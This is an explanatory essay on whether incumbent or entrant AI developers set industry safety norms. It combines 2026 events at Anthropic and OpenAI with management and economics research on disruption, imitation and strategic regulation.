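# Do incumbent labs or new entrants set the safety norms of a technology?

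## What the question asks, and who counts as an incumbent or an entrant

When a new technology can hurt people, the firms that build it usually develop some precautions before any law requires them. A firm may test its product in a particular way or refuse to sell it to customers it cannot identify. Such a precaution becomes a safety norm once firms in the industry expect it of one another, whether or not a law requires it. Firms that enter later, often with something cheaper, may copy the existing precautions, weaken them or skip them. If customers do not mind weaker or missing precautions, the older firms may start to question why they still pay for theirs. The question of which group sets the norm arises in any risky industry. Since about 2019 it has been an active question in artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies build the most capable systems and others catch up some months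 later.

Anthropic, one of those few companies, experienced both outcomes in 2026. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to the company. Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, called this a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Less than seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others kept training without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections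 would set the pace".

So the same company has given both answers to the question. When it first published its policy in 2023, it hoped for a race to the top, in which competition pushes firms to strengthen their safeguards. By 2026 it was preparing for something closer to a race to the bottom, in which competition pushes firms to weaken them. Neither episode settles much by itself, because Altman's promise required little when he made it, and Anthropic concedes in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

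### Roles that depend on the rival

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market when a technological shift or a new competitor arrives. An entrant is a firm new to that market. Whether a firm is one or the other depends on the rival and the date, and it can change quickly. When OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, it was the entrant, and Google had the dominant search engine and years of its own research on language models. By January 2025, OpenAI had the established product and was the incumbent when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that worked through problems step by step and that anyone could download. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic because they thought Altman was commercialising AI too fast, as Ough recounts in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (2026). Anthropic therefore began as an entrant against OpenAI, but it is an incumbent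 against any firm that arrived after about 2023.

The same firm can be an incumbent relative to one rival and an entrant relative to another, and its role can change over time. A claim such as "incumbents set the norms" therefore can't be tested until it specifies a rival and a date. These changes of role also let an observer compare how one firm behaved in each, and so distinguish the firm's habits from the effects of its position.

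Two further terms describe a company's capability, regardless of when it entered the field. A leading developer is an AI company whose best models are at or close to the highest capability available at the time. A fast follower reaches similar capability some months later, often at lower cost. A late arrival can become a leading developer, as Anthropic did, and a very old firm can become a fast follower. The distinction matters for safety because the leading developer reaches a dangerous capability first and has to invent a precaution for it. When the fast follower reaches the same capability, the precaution already exists, and the follower can see how burdensome it was.

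### The main AI developers in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the leading developers. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, scored them with an index that combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The best model from each of six developers scored as follows.

| Developer | Country | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
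| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 |
| Zhipu | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 |

Two weeks later, Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, had Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with 60 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5. "The leader" is better understood as a small group whose members keep changing places.

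The followers include the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and two larger Chinese firms, Alibaba (with its Qwen models) and Tencent. They also include xAI, Elon Musk's American AI company, which has merged with his rocket company SpaceX. Meta, the owner of Facebook, is a borderline case. Its Muse Wonder Full had the best score on one of the nine tests, and Muse Wonder came fourth in mid-November on Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers from competing models. The highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), which reports the ranking, cautions that such votes record what users prefer and are not an absolute test of ability.

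How far the followers trail the leader depends on how the gap is measured. Artificial Analysis put the best downloadable model 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of its index and 12 points behind on the new one. The new index relies more on questions that developers cannot see in advance, so the older tests may have overstated the followers' performance. Cheap models also don't come only from followers. Among the ten highest-scoring models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the cheapest to run, at $0.96 per task, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $13.04.

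### The practices in dispute

Most of the argument about safety norms in AI concerns a handful of practices, the first of which is publishing a frontier safety framework. This is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies when it finds them. "Frontier" here means the most capable AI of the day. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that such frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments. For example, under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, the company keeps certain protections in force. These include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, and security against theft of the model.

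The "if" has turned out to be the weak part of an if-then promise. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests are too limited to show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. A rival or regulator trying to tell whether a company has kept its promise faces the same uncertainty.

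A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Google, for example, calls its versions model cards. The framework states in advance what the developer will do about the kinds of findings a system card reports.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers. A company that keeps them on its own computers can filter requests, ban a user or withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, it can do none of this to the copies. Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026, but by 10 November, Souissi reports, they were available as a 1.56-terabyte download. Open-weight is a looser term than open-source, which normally also covers the code and the training data.

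Staged release means giving a model to a few users first and to more as evidence about its risks comes in. The developer might start with invited testers, then add paying customers, then open the model to everyone, and it can stop or go back at each step. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer restrict access to them. A follower that publishes the weights of a similar model can therefore undo a leading developer's staged release without breaking any promise of its own.

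### What makes a precaution a norm

A norm is different from a law or a published promise. A state can enforce a law with fines or bans. A published promise binds only the firm that made it, and the firm can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Some promises are also weaker than others. The policy that dropped the pause introduced a "roadmap" of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals against which it will grade itself, and explicitly not as hard commitments.

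A technical standard is a specification exact enough for two inspectors to reach the same verdict. A standard can exist without a norm. For example, the research organisation RAND has described graded levels of security for model weights. The highest level should stop the most capable state hackers, but RAND calls it "currently not possible", so no firm can reasonably expect it of another. Firms can also start to expect something of one another before anybody has specified it. By the autumn of 2026, two leading developers had promised to let evaluators in, but each could decide for itself what it had promised. OpenAI told NPR, for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that there were no standards for evaluations of this kind.

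Four signs show that a norm has taken hold: other firms adopt the precaution, it survives when it becomes costly, firms that breach it suffer for it, and somebody codifies the voluntary practice as a law, a standard or a condition of contract. All four can be checked in aviation or taxi services as well as in AI, although some are more informative than others.

Adoption is the easiest to count and probably the easiest to overrate. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted "broadly similar" frameworks within a few months of Anthropic publishing its own in September 2023. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. These figures are counts of documents, and documents with the same title can contain very different requirements. Companies that face the same risks and consult the same researchers might also write similar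 policies without copying each other, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence.

A precaution's survival is more informative when keeping it has a downside, such as a delayed product, a lost customer or a rival who pulls ahead. A precaution with no downside will persist whether or not anybody cares about it. Anthropic switched on the weapons-related protections described above in May 2025 and has kept them, with what it calls a reasonable burden on its operations, so they have passed a mild test. Anthropic withdrew the pause promise before it was tested, in anticipation of the burden. That is some evidence about how the promise would have fared, though weaker evidence than a pause begun and then abandoned under pressure.

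Firms can be punished outside court. Customers can leave, insurers can refuse cover, staff can resign, and partners can write the precaution into their contracts. A penalty counts only if it is heavy enough to change what firms do, and bad press alone often isn't. A lack of punishment is hard to interpret, because it may mean that everyone obeys the norm.

Codification is the easiest to trace in documents. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic says these rules require developers to write and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. That is much less demanding than requiring every developer to adopt the safeguards in Anthropic's own framework. Bengio and colleagues write that most risk management in AI remained voluntary in early 2026. Codification is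 also weak evidence of a firm's motives, because a firm may back a rule that costs its competitors more than it costs the firm, a tactic economists call raising rivals' costs.

The four signs establish that a norm exists. Comparing the version that prevailed with the versions each side started from then shows who set it. The incumbents set it if newcomers end up doing roughly what the older firms did, and the entrants set it if the older firms loosen their practice to match the newcomers. The answer can also be split, as when a leading developer supplies the form of a practice, such as publishing a framework, and its least careful competitor determines how strict that practice is.

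### What a newcomer can do with a norm

A newcomer that finds a norm in place has four possible responses:

- It can adopt the norm, including the parts that do the protecting.
- It can adapt it, keeping the outline and changing the content. OpenAI, a newcomer to Anthropic's evaluator plan if not to the market, did this in November 2026, when it signed up four outside organisations on terms that researchers told NPR were far narrower than the access Altman had promised. An adaptation can also be stricter than the original.
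- It can ignore the norm, for example by releasing a powerful model with no system card and no explanation.
- It can replace it with a different precaution that it presents as equal or better. A developer that publishes its weights, and argues that inspection by thousands of outsiders protects the public better than restricted access does, is trying to replace a norm.

Adopting a practice and adapting it can look identical in a press release. To tell them apart, someone has to list what the original practice required and check each item. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, did roughly this with OpenAI's programme and concluded that it was welcome but did not meet the pledge. Ignoring a practice and replacing it are also hard to tell apart, because a firm that has skipped a precaution has a strong incentive to claim afterwards that it had a better one in mind. The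 most useful evidence is whether the substitute existed before anyone complained and whether it protects the same people against the same harm.

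## Management research on who leads after a technological shift, 1942 to the 2020s

Business scholars have studied incumbents and entrants for more than eighty years, mostly to explain which of them wins the customers. Their research rarely addresses safety, but it bears on who sets safety norms because a firm that has lost its market will struggle to make others follow its precautions.

### Creative destruction and dominant designs

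The economist Joseph Schumpeter, whose *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* appeared in 1942, wrote of "gales of creative destruction" that sink weak and outdated companies. King and Baatartogtokh recount this in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), adding that Schumpeter thought the gales vital to any economy because they removed businesses whose abilities had become obsolete. The idea explains why old firms fail, but it is little help in predicting which incumbents will fail or when.

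In 1978 William Abernathy and James Utterback began to divide the process into stages. *Organisational Responses to Discontinuous Innovation* (Macher and Richman, 2004) describes the cycle that grew out of this work. A new technology sets off an "era of ferment", in which old and new firms push rival versions of a product. One version then becomes the dominant design, which the industry treats as standard. After that, firms mostly make small improvements and look for cheaper ways to produce it. AcaWiki's summary of later work by Utterback and Suarez, *Innovation, competition, and industry structure*, adds that many firms leave in a shakeout, and the few survivors grow large and inflexible until the next upheaval.

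The dominant design need not be the best one. Microsoft's DOS became the standard operating system for personal computers because IBM's backing led customers to expect that everyone else would adopt it. King and Baatartogtokh judge Apple's system superior, but it could not gain much of the market. Macher and Richman note that alliances and government regulators also promote particular designs.

### Skills that stop being useful, and assets that don't

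In 1986 Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson sorted technological shifts by their effect on the skills that firms already have. A competence-enhancing shift builds on those skills, while a competence-destroying shift requires skills that established firms lack. The electronic computer, for example, devalued what makers of mechanical calculators knew. *Dynamic Commercialization Strategies for Disruptive Technologies* (Marx, Gans and Hsu, 2014) summarises the findings: established firms tend to start competence-enhancing shifts, and newcomers tend to start competence-destroying ones.

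Tushman and Anderson tested their theory on airlines, cement makers and minicomputer manufacturers. The results supported their basic hypotheses, according to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*. But the airlines went through no competence-destroying shift, so the evidence about such shifts comes from only two industries.

Some incumbents struggled with changes that looked minor. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark explained this in 1990 with the idea of architectural innovation, which changes how a product's parts fit together but leaves the parts themselves largely the same. A maker of large ceiling fans already understands motors and blades, but a small portable fan combines them differently. Macher and Richman explain that a firm builds its routines and channels of information around the old arrangement, which can keep it from recognizing the new one.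 Henderson later studied the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon chips. Established firms invested heavily in new generations of these machines but got less from the investment than entrants did, according to AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*.

David Teece's work, also from 1986, helps explain why so many incumbents survive anyway. To make money from an invention, an inventor almost always needs complementary assets such as factories, marketing and after-sales support. Some of these are generic and anybody can buy them, but others are specialised and take years to build. When an entrant has the invention and an incumbent has the specialised assets, the two have a reason to make a deal. In *Discontinuities, Competition, and Cooperation*, Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) propose, without testing the idea, that the form of the deal depends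 on how well the law protects the entrant's knowledge. They expect the incumbent to form an alliance with the entrant if protection is strong and to buy the entrant if it is weak.

Biotechnology is the standard example. It made much of the drug companies' knowledge of organic chemistry obsolete, but those companies still knew how to run clinical trials, win approval and sell medicines worldwide. *How Incumbent Firms Respond to Emerging Technologies* (Birkinshaw, 2023) follows the largest of them from 1990 to 2020. Pfizer, AstraZeneca, Novartis and Bristol Myers Squibb showed little interest in biotechnology for years, and in 2005 each got less than 5% of its sales from biological drugs. By 2020 every company in the sample got at least 10% of its drug sales from them.

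Moving early was risky. Eli Lilly bought the biotech firm Hybritech for $350 million in 1986 and sold it for $10 million ten years later. Roche paid $2.1 billion for control of Genentech in 1990, and Genentech produced Roche's three best-selling drugs of the 2010s.

### Christensen's disk drives

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School argued that leading firms can fail even when they have the skills and resources to succeed. His main evidence came from disk-drive makers. Incumbents kept their lead when a new drive stored more data, which their customers already wanted. They lost it to entrants when a new drive was smaller, lighter and more rugged but worse by the usual measures. For instance, the 5.25-inch drive held less and ran more slowly than the 8-inch drive, so minicomputer makers rejected it. It then improved, and small drives came to dominate the market.

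Christensen used the term "disruptive innovation" for cases in which a product starts out worse on the measures that main customers value, wins a neglected market, and improves until it displaces the incumbents (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018, *Disruptive Innovation*).

1. Incumbents keep improving their product for their most demanding customers, who pay the best margins. Christensen called this sustaining innovation.
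2. The improvements outrun what less demanding customers can use. This "overshoot" leaves an opening at the bottom of the market.
3. An entrant offers something worse by the usual measures but cheaper, smaller or more convenient. It sells to the least demanding customers (low-end disruption) or to people who previously went without the product (new-market disruption).
4. The incumbent could respond but doesn't. Its own customers have no use for the new product and the margins are thin. Projects with large, identifiable markets win the internal contest for money, even when senior managers want to pursue the new one.
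5. The entrant improves its product and moves up the market in search of better margins. The incumbent wants better margins too, so it gives up its least profitable customers and retreats upwards.
6. The entrant's product becomes good enough for mainstream customers, and they switch.

Each of these decisions is sensible for the firm that makes it. Large steel mills, for example, gave up the cheap, low-margin bars that reinforce concrete to small minimills. This raised the large mills' average margin, even though the bars had helped to pay their overheads. Christensen started with only a correlation between the type of innovation and which firms won. The explanation in steps 4 and 5 came later, partly from mathematical models by Ron Adner and colleagues, in which the segments of a market overlap more as products improve.

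### The check of 77 cases

King and Baatartogtokh noticed that hardly anyone had tested Christensen's theory of disruption. They interviewed at least one expert on each of the 77 examples in two of his books, *The Innovator's Dilemma* and *The Innovator's Solution* (written with Michael Raynor). The experts included historians, business professors and computer scientists. The interviewers asked about four conditions that the theory requires, and did not mention disruption until the end to avoid steering the answers.

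| Condition | Cases where experts doubted it | Share of the 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 24 | 31% |
| The improvements overshot customers' needs | 60 | 78% |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 30 | 39% |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 29 | 38% |

Only seven cases, or 9%, met all four conditions, including Salesforce, Amazon and the accounting program QuickBooks. The result is striking because Christensen and Raynor had picked the cases as illustrations, and because the scoring favoured them. When experts on a case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the condition as met.

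The overshoot test accounts for most of the failures, ruling out 60 cases and leaving at most 17 that could pass. But the survey asked whether improvements had exceeded what "most customers" could absorb, and an entrant at the bottom of the market needs only some customers who have more than they want. A less strict question would probably have let more cases pass. The theory also led to a wrong prediction about disk drives, the industry it was developed from. Christensen and his co-author Joseph Bower warned that makers of 2.5-inch drives would lose out to makers of 1.8-inch ones, but the 1.8-inch drives disappeared.

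In their 2018 review, Christensen and colleagues treat King and Baatartogtokh's study as a sign that the theory needs clearer limits, and they make two general defences rather than answering it point by point. One is that disruption means losing leadership of an industry, which a firm can do without going out of business. This is a fair reply to critics who counted bankruptcies, but King and Baatartogtokh had told the experts they phoned that "floundered" could mean losing significant market share.

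The other defence is that some exceptions support the theory. Hewlett-Packard led the market in laser printers and also came to lead in disruptive ink-jet printers, but it had to set up an independent unit to do it, as the theory recommends. That explanation is reasonable for one company, but the theory becomes hard to refute if it can explain every surviving incumbent this way.

The review also reports some successful predictions. Christensen and two co-authors forecast outcomes in six industries and got four right. In another test, business students guessed which of Intel's new ventures would survive, and their guesses improved after they learned the theory. The reviewers concede that the sample was small and that a venture's survival is a rough measure of market leadership. Disruption therefore happens, and the mechanism describes some cases well, but a low-priced entrant will not necessarily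 go on to displace the incumbents.

### Incumbents that adapt, cooperate or wait

Managers familiar with Christensen's work usually defend against disruption by buying the entrant or setting up an independent unit that competes with the parent company. Gans (2016), in *The Other Disruption*, warns that this is harder than it sounds. Macher and Richman describe how Motorola, IBM and Kodak used new units, joint ventures and acquisitions to enter mobile phones, personal computers and digital imaging. All three made gains, but how long the gains lasted depended on later reorganisations. Macher and Richman chose these firms as success stories, so the cases show that incumbents can adapt, but not how often they succeed.

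Birkinshaw's sample gives a better idea of how often incumbents survive because he didn't pick only famous failures. He traced 58 firms that led six industries in 1990 for thirty years, and most survived. Drug companies, carmakers and electricity companies faced changes in how they made their product, and they converged slowly on the new technology. Film studios and newspapers struggled more with changes in how people consumed their product. Banks also faced changes in consumption but prospered, largely because their banking licences protected their deposit and lending business. The sample leans towards large, well-known companies in North America and Europe, so it is weaker evidence about smaller incumbents.

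Entrants don't always want to replace incumbents. Marx and colleagues used about 15,000 pages of trade journals to trace 579 speech recognition firms from 1952 to 2010. The first products from firms that pioneered a potentially disruptive technology recognized about half as many words as other firms' products. These pioneers were more likely than other firms to compete with incumbents at first and later license their technology or sell their company to an incumbent. Competing proved that the technology worked, and incumbents became willing to pay for it.

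Waiting can also be a strategy. *Disruptive Timing*, a game theory study, models an entrant that chooses when to enter with a new technology and an incumbent that chooses whether and when to switch to it. Both technologies improve on their own, and each firm also learns from using the one it sells. To switch, the incumbent must pay a fixed sum and lose the experience it has built up with the old technology.

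If the new technology improves only moderately faster than the old, the incumbent can become so good at the old one that switching is never profitable. If the new technology improves quickly and switching is cheap, the incumbent can rationally lose customers for a while, switch once the technology has matured, and win some of them back. The study calls this "passing disruption" and suggests Google's response to ChatGPT as a possible case. Immediately replacing its search engine with a chatbot would have cost Google tens of billions of dollars or more in profit. During such a contest, an observer can't tell whether the incumbent is waiting or failing. Google's return to the top of one ranking of AI models in November 2026 is consistent with waiting, although the ranking doesn't measure who is winning in search.

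### What the theories imply for safety

These scholars' theories concern market position and were not meant to explain safety norms, so everything this part says about those norms is inference. Whether firms copy one another's precautions is a question for separate research on imitation and self-regulation.

During an era of ferment, precautions are hard to standardise because the products differ too much. Whoever supplies the dominant design probably also supplies many of its precautions, good or bad. AI developers largely agree on the internal design of language models, but not on whether to publish the weights. Since filters and bans don't apply to downloaded copies, whichever method of delivery becomes standard will limit which safety norms are possible.

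If a shift destroys competence, an incumbent's safety routines may become as outdated as its other skills, and its inspectors may keep testing for the dangers of the old product. The danger is easier to miss in architectural innovation, because it lies in the new combination of parts while each part still passes its usual test. For instance, testing a language model's answers may reveal little about what the model does once it can run programs and send emails. In either case, the incumbent's long safety record is weaker evidence than it looks, and a newcomer might understand the new hazard better.

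The drug industry is a counterexample. Biotechnology changed how companies discovered medicines, but the law still required clinical trials, which the incumbents were good at. Their safety expertise became a complementary asset that newcomers needed. If newcomers could have sold drugs without trials, they would have had much less reason to partner with an incumbent such as Pfizer. Incumbents with costly safety departments can therefore raise their rivals' costs by backing rules that make such departments necessary.

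Christensen's mechanism bears most directly on safety norms. If safety is one of the qualities an industry's main customers pay for, a disruptive entrant starts out offering less of it, along with less of the other qualities they value. As the entrant moves up the market, it adds whatever the next group of customers demands. If those customers insist on safety, the entrant catches up and the incumbents' norm survives. Otherwise, the incumbents may keep the norm for a shrinking group of demanding buyers while the rest of the market does without it.

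It's less clear that an incumbent can overshoot on safety. When King and Baatartogtokh's interviewers asked whether surgery had exceeded patients' needs, a doctor replied, "What would such overshoot look like: too little risk of death?" Patients want the risk of an operation to be as low as possible because they bear it, but the buyer of a product that endangers strangers has less reason to care and may regard even a modest precaution as a nuisance. The theory would then predict the most dilution where the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

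Entrants can also start out safer. Boxed beef, which packers cut and packed centrally, displaced slaughterhouses that critics already considered unsanitary. And when an entrant licenses its technology or sells itself to an incumbent, the incumbent can make its own precautions a condition of the deal. But in the pattern that Marx and colleagues found, the deal follows a period of open competition, during which customers may have grown used to a product without those precautions.

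### Whether AI fits the theory of disruption

The leading AI developers don't fit Christensen's definition of disruption well, although people often call AI companies disruptive. They sell the most capable models available, often at high prices, and keep improving them for demanding users, which is sustaining innovation. Christensen and colleagues reject disruption from the top of the market as incompatible with their theory. The iPhone may be a closer comparison. It cost more than existing phones, worked better and still brought down Nokia. Cambridge Judge Business School cites the iPhone as a problem for the theory, and notes that generative AI may even favour incumbents, because they can bundle it into products their customers already use.

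ChatGPT's challenge to Google is a mixed case. ChatGPT made things up and was worse than a search engine on some measures, but it quickly attracted users from every part of the market, without first spending a long time in a neglected niche.

The developers of cheaper open-weight models look more like low-end entrants. Their best models are less capable than the leaders', but customers can download them, run them on their own machines, alter them and keep their data in-house. Disruption also depends on how a firm makes money. Free weights threaten a company that sells access to a model, but a company that rents out computers can profit from them.

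AI only partly meets the four conditions that King and Baatartogtokh used. The leading developers are improving their products. It is plausible that those products exceed what customers need for routine work such as summarising documents, but doubtful for difficult programming or research, where customers still pay for the strongest model. The leaders are able to respond, and they have not left the cheap end of the market as the steel mills did. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, is both strong and cheap to run. The leaders also had not floundered by late 2026.

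That matters for safety norms because a leader that stays in the cheap market can't reserve its precautions for customers who will pay extra. It has to make them cheap enough for a low-priced product, persuade a government to require its rivals to take them too, or cut them.

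## How safety norms spread, hold or fail within an industry: research since the 1980s

A leading firm that wants to keep its precautions despite cheaper competitors has to get other firms to adopt them too. Since the early 1980s, sociologists, economists and legal scholars have identified several ways this can happen and several reasons it often doesn't. Some of the mechanisms favour established firms as norm-setters, while others favour newcomers and small firms. Much of the evidence concerns pollution, which factories release routinely and can measure, so the findings are less certain to apply to rare disasters.

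### Copying when nobody knows what works

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three kinds of pressure to explain why organisations in the same field tend to grow alike (*The iron cage revisited*, reprinted as DiMaggio and Powell, 2000). Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organisations on which a firm depends. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods and carry them from one employer to the next. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because a firm that can't tell what works copies another firm.

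Mimetic pressure should be strong in safety because serious accidents are rare. A newcomer that has never had one can't tell whether its precautions are good or it has been lucky, so established firms' practices are an obvious model to copy.

In *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, Haunschild and Miner tested what firms copy by looking at which investment banks buyers chose as advisers in 539 corporate acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. Buyers copied choices that many other firms had made and choices made by firms of a certain type. They also copied choices that had turned out well for others, but only when the outcome was very conspicuous. Greater uncertainty led to more copying of common choices, but not of successful ones.

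If the pattern in how firms choose banks also holds for safety precautions, a norm can spread because many firms or prominent firms follow it, whether or not it prevents accidents. That helps incumbents while they are the majority, but a lax practice would spread the same way once enough newcomers had adopted it.

Firms also turn down projects that have worked for other firms. The Cato Institute's *Green firms bearing gifts* describes a project in which the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, helped the chemical company Dow cut toxic emissions by 37% and save $5.6 million a year. The group then contacted 65 other firms about similar projects, and none accepted.

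### Rules that cost rivals more

A leader that can't rely on rivals to copy its precaution can ask a government to make it compulsory. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why this can be profitable even if the leader's own costs rise. In their model, a dominant firm sets the price and many small competitors decide how much to sell at that price. When the small firms' costs rise, they sell less, which lets the dominant firm charge more. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost.

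Suppose that a safety rule costs the leader 2 per unit and the follower 5, and that it lifts the price by 4. If both keep selling the same amount, the rule has these effects:

| Change per unit | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +4 | +4 |
| Cost | +2 | +5 |
| Profit | +2 | −1 |

The result depends heavily on how far the price can rise, which depends on the buyers. If buyers had no alternative and needed the follower's output as well as the leader's, the price could rise by the full 5, so the leader would gain 3 and the follower would lose nothing. If buyers could easily switch to another product, the price couldn't rise at all, and the leader would lose 2.

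Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible tactic than selling at a loss to drive them out. The dominant firm doesn't have to lose money first, and it gains even if the rival stays in business. They noted that a compulsory product standard might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the early models dealt with costs that vary with output. Many safety rules instead impose a fixed cost, such as the cost of running a testing department. If the department costs 20 million a year, it adds 0.20 per unit for a firm that sells 100 million units a year and 2 per unit for a firm that sells 10 million. A rule can therefore favour the larger firm even when both are equally good at complying.

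Followers can lobby too. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, imagined a contest in which the supporters of a rule must outbid its opponents. With the numbers in the table, the leader would spend up to 2 for each unit it sells and the follower up to 1, so the follower could block the rule only if it sold more than twice as much as the leader. Both groups of firms sometimes gain from a rule, at buyers' expense, because the price rises by more than either group's average cost.

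A leading company that profits from a safety rule may still be right about the danger. Salop and colleagues point out that a rule can benefit both consumers and its corporate backers, and that researchers had done very little to test which explanation matters more. They offer a limited check: an observer can dismiss the motive of profiting at rivals' expense if the rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and its backers' profits. Otherwise, the observer still has to work out whether the rule prevents enough harm to justify its cost. The same applies when critics accuse leading AI companies of seeking rules against their rivals.

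### Going beyond the law to shape the law

A government may hesitate to require a precaution because it doesn't know what compliance would cost. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, sets out how a leader can change its mind by taking the precaution early:

1. Two firms can use either a cheap, harmful technology or a clean one that costs more. The leader can run the clean one more cheaply than its rival can. Both firms know the costs, but the government doesn't, and it suspects that they are too high to justify a rule.
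2. The leader switches to the clean technology voluntarily. It earns less for a while, because its rival doesn't switch.
3. The government infers that a firm would accept this loss only if the clean technology were fairly cheap, and makes it compulsory.
4. The rival's costs rise by more than the leader's, and the leader recovers its loss through higher profits.

If the leader only announced that the precaution was affordable, the government would have no reason to believe it, because the leader would benefit from the rule whether or not the claim was true.

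Denicolò concedes that the conditions are restrictive. The leader must profit from the rule despite its own higher costs, and care enough about future profits to accept the early loss. The government must start out doubtful about the rule, and the rule must be one that is worth having only if compliance is cheap.

In the version with two competing firms and a simple demand curve, the leader profits only if its cost advantage over the rival exceeds its own cost of complying. If complying costs the leader 2 and the rival 5, the advantage is 3, so the leader still gains. But the price rises by only a third of the combined cost increase, or about 2.3 instead of 4, which leaves the leader a gain of about 0.3 per unit. In another version, the rule keeps out a newcomer that can't recover its cost of entry if it has to use the clean technology.

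The signal can also mislead, because a leader for whom the precaution is expensive may sometimes adopt it as a bluff if future profits matter enough. The government may then impose a rule that does more harm than good.

Denicolò gives two real examples. The oil company Arco developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked California's air regulator to base its standards on it. Arco supported the resulting rules, which the industry association strongly opposed, and the industry became more concentrated afterwards. DuPont held patents on substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer. In the mid-1980s it left an alliance of producers and lobbied for tighter limits, which later gave it substantial market power. Both companies profited from a stricter norm, although neither case proves that the regulators acted because of the signal.

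A head start can instead lead to a weaker rule. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, modelled a market in which one firm sells a better product than the other and the government plans a minimum standard. If the firm with the better product can commit to a level of quality before the government decides, the government sets a weaker standard and society is worse off. Their related working paper, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, helps explain why the leader might want a weaker standard. A minimum standard makes the two products more alike, which lowers prices and cuts the industry's profits.

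The models' predictions differ because the leader has a different kind of advantage in each. Denicolò's leader can comply more cheaply than its rival, so it gains when everyone has to comply. In the other model, the leader profits from being better than its rival, so it loses when the rival improves. A company that sells itself as the safe choice may therefore prefer a legal minimum well below its own practice.

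### Firms with less to lose

Leblebici and colleagues (1991) studied the history of American radio broadcasting and found that new practices began with fringe firms and that central firms later adopted them. Schneiberg cites their work as an exception in a field that usually attributes such changes to outside shocks. Fringe firms have little standing to lose by breaking with convention, while central firms benefit from the existing arrangement. The study concerned business practices in general, but a new precaution, or the habit of doing without one, could presumably also spread from fringe firms to central ones.

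Newcomers can also win over the regulator first. Cable television operators did this by presenting their service in terms that regulators already favoured, according to *Entrepreneurship in Regulated Markets* (2017). Incumbents needed time and effort to change the regulators' good first impression, and the operators grew in the meantime. Denicolò's leader also moves first, so the advantage may belong to whichever firm reaches the regulator early, whether it is new or established.

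Liability law gives a firm with few assets less reason to be careful, because the firm can lose no more than it owns and its victims bear the rest of the harm. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof" problem. Suppose an accident would cause 1,000 million of harm, and a precaution costing 2 million would cut the chance of it from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce the expected harm by 5 million, but a firm with assets of 100 million would reduce its own expected liability by only 0.5 million, which is less than the precaution costs.

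| Amounts in millions | Firm that can pay in full | Firm with 50 million in assets |
|---|---|---|
| Most it can lose in an accident | 1,000 | 50 |
| Expected loss without the precaution | 10 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss with the precaution | 5 | 0.25 |
| Saving from the precaution | 5 | 0.25 |
| Cost of the precaution | 2 | 2 |

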